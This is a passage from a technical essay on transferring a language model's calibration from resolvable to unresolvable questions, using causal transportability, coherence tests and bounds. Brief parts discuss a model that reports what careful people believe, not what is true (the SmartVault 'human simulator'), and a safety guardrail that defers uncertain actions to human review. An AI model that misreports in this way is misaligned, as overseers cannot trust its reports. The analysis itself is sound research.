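where M is the number of candidates and Δ is the difference in mean squared error between the best candidate and its rivals in the target. Kostin and colleagues prove for linear regression that a procedure of theirs can succeed with about this many answers, given enough source data and a limited shift in the features. They also prove that no procedure can reliably do much better, even with unlimited source data and only two candidates. Large differences between the populations tend to produce a large Δ, so partial causal knowledge is most valuable when the populations differ a lot.

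A researcher who ignores the source and fits a regression with d features needs about d/ε target answers to get within ε of the lowest possible error. With a good set of candidates, about d answers can be enough. For 20 features and an ε of 0.01, this reduces the number of answers needed from about 2,000 to about 20, ignoring constant factors.

For unresolvable questions, n is zero. If the analyst's causal knowledge leaves two candidate calibration curves, the analyst cannot use source data to choose between them, however much their predictions differ. The analyst would need a stronger argument about the mechanisms or would have to report both curves.

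### Choosing a checkable target that resembles an uncheckable one

The failed transfer from PopQA to MMLU refutes the claim that a calibrator that works on one set of questions will work on any other. Successful transfers are harder to interpret. The calibrator from MMLU-Pro did well on MMLU, but both contain multiple-choice exam questions, and Qwen3-8B had similar accuracy on them (75% and 83%). An analyst who inferred from this that calibration would also transfer to unresolvable questions would have to argue that those questions differ from resolvable ones no more than MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU.

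A more relevant test would use a target population as close as possible to the questions of interest. For example, an analyst could sort historical questions by how long their answers took to emerge, calibrate the model on those settled within a year, and test it on those that stayed open until an archive was unsealed decades later. The model would have to give its probabilities without access to anything published after the archive opened. Suppose that, of the statements it rates at 80%, 80% are true in the first group, 74% in a group that took ten years, and 66% in a group that took fifty. It would then be hard to defend applying the first group's calibration curve to questions that never resolve.

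A figure that stayed near 80% in all three groups would be better evidence for transfer than any number of moves between exam benchmarks. The strength of that evidence would still depend on why the late answers became available. If archives tend to release files that confirm an accusation and destroy those that would refute it, the resolved questions in every group contain too many true statements, and the figure could be much lower than 80% among the questions that remain open.

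## What can be tested on questions that have no available answers?

Even the archive test covers only questions that somebody eventually settled. For those that stay open, an analyst can still ask the model related questions and compare its reports with one another. If the model has learned to report differently on unresolvable questions, which puts an S-node at the report Q, comparing the reports may reveal this. Consistent reports do not rule out S-nodes at the answer Y, the direct evidence E or the testimony T, because those concern how the missing answers arise and what traces they leave, and the reports can agree whether or not these mechanisms differ.

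### Coherence tests

Probabilities have to fit together whether or not anyone knows the answers. Let A be "Constantine privately believed in the Christian God in 312" and B the same statement about his mother. Then:

- complementation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1;
- conjunction: P(A and B) is no greater than P(A) or P(B);
- total probability: P(A) = P(B) P(A | B) + P(not B) P(A | not B).

Reports that satisfy all such rules are coherent. A model that reports 60% for A and 55% for its negation is incoherent, and we can tell without knowing anything about Constantine.

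Sometimes incoherence also reveals miscalibration. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on resolvable statements and their negations. It then reports 80% for each of 1,000 unresolvable statements and 40% for each of their negations. If the calibration curve carried over, 800 of the statements and 400 of the negations would be true, or 1,200 in total. But exactly one of each pair is true, so the total must be 1,000. The curve therefore doesn't carry over to these questions, although nobody can say whether the 80%, the 40% or both are wrong. The check also works if the model is imperfectly calibrated on resolvable questions. An analyst replaces each report with the curve's share of true statements for that report. If the curve carries over, these shares must average 50% across all the statements and negations.

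A mismatch between the reports for statements and their negations proves miscalibration only if the sums lean consistently to one side of 100%. Suppose instead that half of the 1,000 statements are true and the model reports 50% for all of them. It has better evidence for the negations and reports 80% for 500 of them, of which 400 are true, and 20% for the rest, of which 100 are true. Each pair of reports then adds up to 130% or 70%, yet the model is calibrated at every value it reports.

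In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran tests of this kind on Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe that answers with a probability instead of text, and on the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 of the items, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions.

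Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation missed a total of 100% by 6.4 percentage points on average, about five times what its variation between identical requests would produce. For Qwen3.8-27B, the result depended on how the probability was obtained. Reading it from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the next word gave an average miss of 29.3 points, with totals that tended to fall below 100%, and in 196 pairs the model rejected both the statement and its negation. Asking the model to state a probability gave an average miss of 12.2 points, with totals that tended to exceed 100%. An analyst therefore has to choose an elicitation method before measuring calibration and use the same method on the unresolvable questions.

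Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 114% on average. It therefore gave an average probability of 38% to statements of which exactly a third were true. Li and colleagues could find this calibration error without looking at the correct labels. Asking Jev which of the three labels applied would not have revealed the error, because its probabilities for that question always add up to 100%. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) applies a related check to labels arranged in a hierarchy and compares the disagreements with accuracy and calibration.

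### Direct answers and averages over a hidden cause

The Scientist AI Predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over explanations that the Explainer proposes. If the Predictor is coherent, the two answers agree. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven current language models already have this property, although nobody trained them the way the Scientist AI design requires.

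In one item, several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. The prompt gives each source's track record and says how often careful and careless sources are right. It doesn't say which kind of source the Vigoum Gazette is, so the model has to infer this. The correct probabilities are 25.8% that the Gazette is careful, 11.4% that the plant will close if it is, and 37.4% that the plant will close if it isn't. The overall probability is therefore

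0.258 × 11.4% + 0.742 × 37.4% = 30.7%

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the average computed from its other answers. Other items were about machine faults and claims that combine several facts, and used invented names so the models couldn't answer from memory. He measured the gap between the direct and computed answers in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

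He also put some items to the models in three wordings, to separate gaps that come and go with the wording from gaps that persist:

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error of direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
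| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The two most coherent models were off by less than two percentage points on average. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging repeated answers would shrink it. Much of Gemini's gap would persist after averaging. The persistent gap is a root-mean-square over a subset of items, so a few large gaps can push it above the average gap. Persistent gaps also varied from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them. The persistent-gap estimates rest on only 83 comparisons per model, so their intervals are wide, and only those for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku exclude zero.

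Gaps were close to zero on the fault and source items that stated every number. They were largest where the evidence was verbal and the claim combined several facts, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Most questions about history or motives resemble these verbal items more than they resemble calculations.

Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is arithmetic and would hold for unresolvable questions too, because if a direct answer and an average differ by 0.8, at least one must be off by 0.4 or more. The rest of the correlation comes from items with known answers, so using it to flag bad reports on unresolvable questions would itself be a transfer between populations. A large gap also doesn't show which answer to trust. When the gap was large, the direct answer was usually worse than the average for Gemini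 but better for Haiku. Over all items, the average was closer to the truth than the direct answer only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model, which is mild evidence against averaging over explanations to improve answers.

### Tests of what a statement means to the model

A coherent model may still read statements differently from its users. Bengio and colleagues propose testing the semantic premises in any actual implementation, and suggest several kinds of test:

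- minimal pairs, which are two statements that differ in one respect, here that one asserts a fact and the other attributes it to someone;
- paraphrases and translations, which should receive the same probability;
- entailments and contradictions, which limit how the probabilities of related statements can differ;
- statements of fact in domains where the training data contained mostly people's claims.

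They would also inspect the Explainer's proposed explanations and check whether the Predictor's answers about a fact are consistent with its answers about who claimed it.

A minimal pair for the factories might be "the tannery discharged no solvent" and "the manager said that the tannery discharged no solvent". Suppose the record contains the manager's denial, and the analyst adds to the prompt that the manager knew nobody could ever check it. The probability that he made the denial should stay near 100%, while the probability that the denial is true should fall. Entailment requires that "the tannery discharged eleven barrels of solvent" receive no higher probability than "the tannery discharged solvent".

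Nobody appears to have published results of these tests for a Scientist AI Predictor. LawZero, which is developing the system, lists none among its research, but its list also omits the paper that proposes the tests, so their absence is only weak evidence that nobody has run them. Bengio and colleagues mention that fine-tuning an existing language model on their objective could provide evidence about the approach, and researchers could run these tests on such a model before anyone builds a full Predictor.

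Li and colleagues have run parts of the programme on other models. They asked for the probability of the same event in two wordings, "not X" and "either Y or Z". Jev's answers differed by 6.0 points on average and Qwen3.8-27B's by 10.6. They also tested entailment. If one label applying implies that another doesn't, the first statement should not get a higher probability than the second. Jev broke this rule by more than five points in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 14.5%. The study used only one phrasing for each kind of question, so some of these apparent logical errors may only reflect sensitivity to wording.

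The nearest test of factual and attributed statements is Nguyen and Salim's *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026). They told ten open-weight models statements like "I believe that X" and then asked "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but when X was false the models gave it only 48.3% of the time, averaged over four verbs such as "believe" and "think". An instruction not to check the facts raised this to 80.7%. The models could evidently distinguish what the user believed from what was true, but by default they often answered whether X was true. The worry about a Predictor is the reverse, that it will answer what people believe when someone asks what is true. Models may also confuse the two less when the belief is someone else's. In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), an earlier evaluation, models confirmed true beliefs about 95%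 of the time when a third person held them and 92% of the time when the user did.

A harder pair would be "x" and "a careful person with the available evidence would conclude x". A human simulator, like the one in the SmartVault, treats these as the same. One can be true and the other false only where the evidence misleads careful people. If testers describe such a case in the prompt and include the deception, a careful person who reads the prompt is no longer misled, so the simulator gives the right answer. If they leave the deception out, they need to know about a real deception, which makes the question resolvable.

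### Coherent and wrong

A model that reports accepted opinion can pass every coherence test. Suppose that 1,000 towns each had a tannery and a paint works, all long demolished, and that people in every town believe the managers' denials. The model reports what a careful reader of the local records would conclude:

| Which factories discharged solvent | Model's probability | Actual share of towns |
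|---|---|---|
| Both | 5% | 50% |
| Only the tannery | 5% | 10% |
| Only the paint works | 15% | 20% |
| Neither | 75% | 20% |

The model therefore reports 10% for "the tannery discharged solvent", 20% for "the paint works discharged solvent", and 5% for both being true. It reports 90% and 80% for the negations of the first two statements. Given that the paint works discharged solvent, the model's probability that the tannery did is 5/20 = 25%, and given that the paint works didn't, it is 5/80 = 6.25%. These satisfy the law of total probability, since 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 6.25% = 10%. The probabilities are consistent with each other, but 60% of the tanneries and 70% of the paint works discharged solvent.

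The check on pairs doesn't detect this miscalibration either. The model's reports for a statement and its negation average 50%, as they should, even though 60% of the statements it rates at 10% are true and only 40% of those it rates at 90% are. Potash's results contain a milder version of this problem. When GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answer and average agreed to within 0.1, its direct answer was still 0.25 from the truth on average, or about six points near 50%. Some of this error arises because a model must guess what number an item's author meant by a word like "usually".

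### What each test could expose

Testing coherence only on unresolvable questions provides little evidence about transport, which concerns differences between populations. If Jev's three probabilities added up to 114% on both kinds of question, its calibration curve for resolvable questions would already include the bias. An analyst should run each test on both populations and look for a difference in the results. Neither Potash nor Li and colleagues could make this comparison, because all their items have answers.

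| Test | What a difference between the populations would suggest |
|---|---|
| Complementation, conjunction, total probability | S-node at Q: the model combines evidence differently |
| Paraphrase and translation | S-node at Q: the model reacts to the style of the question |
| Factual and attributed statements | S-node at Q: the model takes facts for opinions, or the reverse |
| Entailment and contradiction | S-node at Q: the model interprets related statements inconsistently |
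| How often the model gives each report | An S-node somewhere, without showing where |

The paraphrase test would probably detect the earlier model's overconfidence about vaguely worded statements. Changing what the prompt says about a manager's risk of exposure would show whether the model discounts testimony that nobody can check. This test can't detect an S-node at T, because it doesn't measure whether such testimony is actually less reliable, or by how much.

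None of the tests of coherence and meaning can detect an S-node at Y, because the factory diagram has no arrow from Y to Q. If someone could reverse the true answer to every unresolvable question and leave the content, evidence and testimony unchanged, the model would return the same reports, and every test that uses only reports would give the same result.

A change at Y can affect how often the model gives each report, because it usually changes the evidence too. When only 20% of the demolished tanneries had discharged solvent, the model rated 32% of the statements at 80%. It would also have rated 32% of them at 80% if half of the tanneries had discharged solvent and the surviving samples pointed to a discharge in 52% of the true cases and 12% of the false ones. Rarer discharges (an S-node at Y) and different samples (an S-node at E) can therefore produce each report equally often, although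 50% of the statements rated at 80% are true in the first case and 81% in the second. If the only surviving evidence is a denial from every manager, the model may report 20% for every statement, regardless of how many are true.

### How much a passed test is worth

Passing a test supports transport only to the extent that a model whose calibration curve didn't carry over would probably have failed it. Tests differ a lot in how likely such a model is to fail them. Suppose a model is coherent on resolvable questions but doubles all its log-odds on unresolvable ones, so that it reports 94% where it should report 80%, and 6% where it should report 20%. It always passes the complementation test, because 94% and 6% still add up to 100%. But it can fail the total probability test. If B has a probability of 50%, and A has a probability of 90% given B and 50% otherwise, then A should have a probability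 of 70%. The model reports 84% for A directly, but its reports of 50% for B, 99% for A given B, and 50% for A otherwise imply 74%.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the curve carries over, a 10% chance that it fails because of the way the model reports, and a 40% chance that it fails because of a difference at Y that leaves the reports unchanged. If the curve carries over, the model passes the total probability test 90% of the time, since even a calibrated model can be somewhat incoherent. If the model has a reporting fault, it passes 10% of the time. If the difference is at Y, it passes 90% of the time, because its reports are unaffected. By Bayes' rule, passing the test raises the chance that the curve carries over from 50% to only 55%, and failing the test lowers it to 28%. If the analyst had considered only a reporting fault, and thought it as likely as the curve carrying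 over, a pass would have raised the chance to 90%.

These figures are invented, but they suggest that coherence tests are most useful to someone who already has good reasons to leave out the S-nodes at Y, E and T. The tests become less useful if developers train a model to pass them. The Scientist AI's objective penalises inconsistent probabilities, so a well-trained Predictor might pass even with a fault in how it reports. If a faulty Predictor passed 80% of the time instead of 10%, a pass would raise the analyst's probability from 50% to only 51%. Developers could preserve some of the tests' value by keeping certain checks out of training, such as translations into one particular language or statements about one period of history.

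## What can still be concluded when the diagram does not permit transport?

An S-node at Y, E or T prevents an analyst from applying the curve for resolvable questions to unresolvable ones, and no test of the model's reports can justify removing it. But this rules out only an exact figure from a single source. An analyst with records of several kinds of resolvable question can sometimes combine them to get an exact figure, and one who can't may still be able to give a range.

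### Taking each mechanism from a different source

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, consider a drug (X) that changes a biomarker (Z), which in turn affects survival (Y). Suppose that hidden factors affect who takes the drug as well as how they fare, so observing the target population isn't enough. City A shares the target's mechanism for the biomarker but not for survival, and city B shares the mechanism for survival but not for the biomarker. Neither city's experiments determine the drug's effect in the target, but together they do:

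P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))

= Σ_z P*(y | do(z)) P*(z | do(x))

= Σ_z P_B(y | do(z)) P_A(z | do(x))

The second line uses rules 2 and 3 of the do-calculus, which apply because the drug affects survival only through the biomarker. The third line takes each factor from the city that shares it with the target. If the drug lowers the biomarker in 60% of people in city A, and in experiments in city B 90% of people with a low biomarker and 70% of the rest survive, then 82% of treated people in the target would survive (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70%).

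Analysts can keep track of several sources with a selection diagram that has a separate set of S-nodes for each one. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2025) calls this a collective selection diagram. *General Transportability* (Lee, Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) gives an algorithm that looks for a transport formula using any combination of experiments and observations from any number of populations. If it finds no formula, none exists without further assumptions about the form of the equations.

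The same approach works for a calibration curve. In the factory example, the model reports 80% when a water sample points to a discharge. Suppose the demolished factories differ from the standing ones in two ways. Only 20% of them discharged solvent, and their samples came from a crude test that is right 60% of the time. One family of resolved questions concerns old factories whose sites survive. Of these factories, 20% discharged solvent, but their samples are right 80% of the time. Another family concerns recent factories that used the crude test, and half of these discharged solvent.

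| Questions | Factories that discharged | Samples that are right | True among statements rated 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old factories, surviving sites | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Recent factories, crude test | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Demolished factories | 20% | 60% | 27% |

The last figure is 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4). It is far below both sources' figures, so averaging their curves would give a badly wrong answer of 55%. Pearl and Bareinboim contrast their approach with traditional ways of combining studies, which average out the differences between populations instead of using what the populations have in common. The combination also implies that the model will rate 44% of the target's statements at 80%. The analyst can check this without knowing any answers, and a very different share would show that at least one borrowed mechanism is wrong.

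### Which questions could supply which mechanism?

The medieval murder was an example of this approach, since the analyst took the mechanisms for the answer, the evidence and the testimony from three sources and ran the model to get its reports. In general, the three mechanisms require different kinds of resolved question:

- For the answer Y, the analyst needs cases of the same kind that somebody settled for reasons unrelated to the answer, such as a random sample of old industrial sites.
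- For the direct evidence E, the analyst needs cases where people know what happened and can also see what traces remain. Researchers could create these by taking well-documented events and withholding everything that would not have survived for five centuries.
- For the testimony T, the analyst needs statements from people who believed that nobody could ever check them. DNA testing has provided some, because witnesses at trials held before its invention could not have expected it.

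Private motives remain the hardest case. Diaries and confessions reveal a few, but people who write candid diaries may differ from those who don't. If every available source may differ from the target at Y, adding more such sources doesn't help. Bareinboim and Pearl note that when all the sources have the same selection diagram and one of them isn't enough, combining them isn't enough either.

Borrowing E and T from different sources also assumes that they have no hidden common cause. Suppose a flood destroyed the samples from some factories and drove away the neighbours. Evidence and testimony would then tend to be missing together, and the analyst could not learn how often from two separate sources. The analyst would need either a source that shares both mechanisms or a record of which sites were flooded.

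### Searching all the models that fit

When no combination of sources gives an exact figure, the diagram and the data may still exclude some values. Suppose that the only S-node is at E, that half of the statements in each population are true, and that the model rates 70% of the target's statements at 80%. Of every 1,000 target statements, 500 are true and 700 have that rating. At most 500 of the 700 can be true, and at least 200 must be, because only 300 statements have other ratings. So between 29% and 71% of the statements rated 80% are true. The analyst still doesn't know how the evidence has changed, but can conclude that the model is overconfident when it reports 80%, without knowing which of the target's statements are true.

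Jalaldoust and colleagues developed a general method for finding such limits. They call a quantity partially transportable if the source data and the selection diagram give a bound on it that holds in every compatible model. They mainly use the method to bound a classifier's risk, or average error, in a population with no available data.

The method depends on a way of listing all the compatible models. Take a yes-or-no cause X and a yes-or-no outcome Y. Whatever hidden factors are at work, each case has one of two values of X, and its outcome responds to X in one of four ways: always yes, always no, the same as X, or the opposite of X. Eight probabilities, one for each combination, can therefore represent any causal model of the two variables. The analyst writes such a list for every source and for the target, with two kinds of constraint:

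- each source's list must reproduce that source's data;
- wherever a source has no S-node at a variable, the probabilities that govern that variable must be the same in the source's list and the target's.

A computer then searches for the target list with the highest error, and that error is the bound. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, meaning that no smaller bound holds for every compatible model, so lowering it requires more information or stronger assumptions. In one of their examples, a classifier is wrong in about 10% of cases in one source and 6% in another, but in 18% in the worst compatible target.

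The lists grow quickly, since a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes can respond to them in 2^1,024 ways. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore represent each mechanism with a neural network and use the same network for two populations wherever the diagram has no S-node. Their algorithm, Neural-TR, first takes whatever it can directly from a source, then searches over the remaining mechanisms for the worst case. This makes larger problems feasible, but the search might miss the worst case and report a bound that is too optimistic.

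They tested Neural-TR on the three classifiers discussed earlier, which predict from the causes and a clue, from the causes alone, and from a consequence. The classifier that used the clue was wrong in at most 4% of cases in the sources, but in 90% in the worst compatible target. The other two did about as well in the worst case as in the sources. In another experiment, classifiers had to judge whether a handwritten digit was five or higher. The colour of the digit agreed with the correct answer 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, and the diagram allowed the colour mechanism to change in the target:

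| How the classifier was trained | Error in the worst compatible target |
|---|---|
| To minimise average error in the sources | 95% |
| To do well in the worse of the two sources | 90% |
| To use features with a stable relation to the answer | 65% |
| On images without colour | 25% |
| By Causal Robust Optimization | 25% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time. Jalaldoust and colleagues also propose Causal Robust Optimization, which uses Neural-TR to find the worst target for the current classifier, generates data from that target, and retrains the classifier on all the data generated so far. It repeats these steps until the worst case stops getting worse. They acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because only their method received the selection diagram, which showed in advance that colour might be unreliable.

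An analyst could apply the same search to calibration by finding the largest and smallest possible share of the target's statements that are both rated 80% and true. Dividing both values by the observable share rated 80% gives a range for the calibration curve at 80%. The reports on unresolvable questions would add constraints and could make the range narrower than one based on the sources alone. But the range, like a transport formula, can be wrong if the diagram is missing an S-node.

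### Which newer methods need answers from the target?

The standard theory assumes that each variable has the same causes in both populations. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) relaxes this assumption. In its first example, the variables are digits, and the outcome in the source is X₁ − X₂ plus noise, wrapped around to stay between 0 and 9. In the target, X₃ replaces X₁, so no set of covariates has the same relation to the outcome in both populations. But a learner who knows that both outcomes come from noisy subtraction can learn subtraction in the source and apply it to the right variables in the target. The paper extends this approach to chains of mechanisms. For example, a learner who has seen only maximum, minimum and subtraction can combine them to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

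This method could help when questions about history and physics have different causal graphs but share some mechanisms. If the learner knows both graphs and which mechanisms match, the method requires no answers from the target. Without that knowledge, it builds many candidate predictors from the source and uses target answers to choose among them. The number of target answers required grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps in the chain. Unresolvable questions provide no target answers, so the method can be used on them only when the learner has full causal knowledge.

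The method from *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, where people's hidden moral values vary between panels, needs no target answers either. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim alter the part of a model's internal representation that indicates who responded, but leave the part that predicts what such a person would answer. This produces a range of possible target panels, and they train a classifier to do well on the worst of them. On coloured digits where the usual relation between colour and answer was reversed, the classifier was right 76% of the time, compared with about 10% for standard methods. The guarantee requires every altered representation to correspond to a case that could occur in the target, and they point out that nobody can test this without target data.

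*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) considers cases where a causal effect is not transportable or the target has no data. Its method learns a single map that turns the source's causal model into an approximation of the target's and changes only the mechanisms that may differ. The map's error then gives an interval for each causal effect of interest. Without target data, an analyst has to set a limit on how far the mechanisms may have shifted. In tests on synthetic and ecological data, the intervals contained the true value when this limit was large enough for the actual shift. Felekis and colleagues could confirm that because they knew the shift. Also specifying the shift's direction and size in advance could make the intervals several times narrower, but this helps only if the actual shift is consistent with that specification.

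Bounds can also guide a learner that will see some outcomes. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, derive ranges for the reward of each action from data on other populations. The learner can discard an action without trying it if its best possible reward is below the worst possible reward of another action. The learner still observes rewards in the target population, and its performance guarantee holds only if the initial ranges are correct.

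| Method | Answers from the target | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Partial transportability | None | The selection diagram |
| Composed mechanisms, graphs known | None | Which mechanisms match |
| Composed mechanisms, graphs unknown | Some | The source contains the necessary mechanisms |
| Hidden cause that varies | None | People with the same values answer alike; altered cases can occur in the target |
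| Causal abstractions | None | A limit on how far mechanisms shift |
| Ranges for rewards | Observed as the learner acts | The initial ranges are correct |

Each method that works without answers requires more causal knowledge instead. A simple bound on the calibration curve makes it easier to see how much the result depends on this knowledge.

### A bound on one point of the calibration curve

Take all the unresolvable statements that the model rates at 80%, and divide them into strata, which are groups with the same recorded content and type of evidence. Suppose that transport is justified for strata containing 70% of these statements, and that the transport formula gives 78% true for them. Nothing is known about the other 30%, perhaps because such questions never resolve or because an S-node at Y remains. If u is the unknown share of true statements in these remaining strata, then

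P*(Y=1 | Q=0.8) = 0.7 × 78% + 0.3 × u = 54.6% + 0.3u

Since u is between 0 and 100%, the target's figure is between 54.6% and 84.6%. The model could be perfectly calibrated on the target, which would require about 85% of the statements in the remaining strata to be true. It could also be overconfident by 25 percentage points.

This range is 30 points wide, equal to the share of statements in the remaining strata. A larger source sample would make the 78% more precise, but it wouldn't narrow the range. If the 78% has a standard error of three points, each end of the range has a standard error of about two.

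Few people would take u = 0 seriously. An analyst might assume instead that u differs from 78% by no more than some limit:

| Assumed limit | Remaining strata | All statements rated 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 73% to 83% | 76.5% to 79.5% |
| 10 points | 68% to 88% | 75% to 81% |
| 20 points | 58% to 98% | 72% to 84% |
| None | 0% to 100% | 54.6% to 84.6% |

The model is slightly overconfident at 80% if the limit is five points, but it may be perfectly calibrated if the limit is ten. The reports, the source record and the transported 78% are the same in every row, so an analyst who states only the narrow range presents an assumption as a measurement. The limit should appear next to the range.

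Some evidence can make a limit more or less reasonable. In the invented archive example, the share of true statements among those rated at 80% fell from 80% to 66% as questions took longer to resolve. That 14-point drop occurred among questions people could check, so a limit of five points would be hard to defend for questions nobody can check. A limit of 20 points would be easier to defend, but the archive figures don't rule out a larger difference.

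An assumption about direction can also help. If the analyst can argue that statements in the remaining strata are no more likely to be true than the others with the same rating, u is at most 78%, and the range becomes 54.6% to 78%. This would show that the model is overconfident at 80%, but not by how much.

### When to give an interval or no answer

Whether a range is narrow enough depends on the decision. Suppose an editor wants a policy for all the historical claims that the model rates at 80%. If the editor requires at least half of the claims to be true, the range of 54.6% to 84.6% is enough to justify printing them, because all of it is above 50%. If the editor requires 90%, the range is enough to justify not printing them, because all of it is below 90%. In both cases, the range should replace the model's 80%, but there is no need to abstain.

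If the requirement is 75%, the range includes values above and below it. To meet the requirement, at least 68% of the statements in the remaining strata must be true, because 54.6% + 0.3 × 68% = 75%. An editor who can defend that figure can print the claims. Otherwise, the record doesn't settle whether the claims meet the requirement.

For a single claim, such as the one about a minister's motives, the editor should use the figure for the claim's own stratum instead of the pooled range. If the claim belongs to one of the remaining strata, the range is 0 to 100%, and the system should abstain unless someone will state and defend a limit. Giving the pooled range of 54.6% to 84.6% would make such a claim appear much better supported than it is.

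People often need a single number, for example to place a bet or compare two options. A Bayesian analyst can supply one by judging how likely each value of u is. If the analyst expects u to be 65%, the overall probability is 54.6% + 0.3 × 65% = 74.1%. This is a reasonable way to make a decision and, if the analyst has grounds for the judgement, better than treating every value of u as equally plausible. But the 65% comes from the analyst, so users who disagree with it should be able to see how the result changes.

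Intervals are more of a problem when the acceptable risk is low. Suppose that a guardrail like the one proposed for Scientist AI allows an action only if the probability of harm is below 5%. Suppose also that transport is justified for 70% of the actions it rates at 2%, and that the transported rate of harm for these is 3%. If nothing is known about the other 30%, the overall rate could be as high as 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 100% = 32.1%. Even if their rate is assumed to be within ten points of 3%, the overall rate could still be 6%. Without that assumption, the worst case is below 5% only if transport is justified for at least about 98% of the actions.

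The guardrail can't abstain, because the action either goes ahead or doesn't. A policy that treated all actions rated at 2% alike would have to block all of them or rely on a limit that nobody has verified. A better policy would allow the actions in strata where transport is justified and send the rest to a person for review. Review helps only if the reviewer has evidence that the guardrail lacked. Otherwise, the reviewer would be guessing about the same unknown rate.
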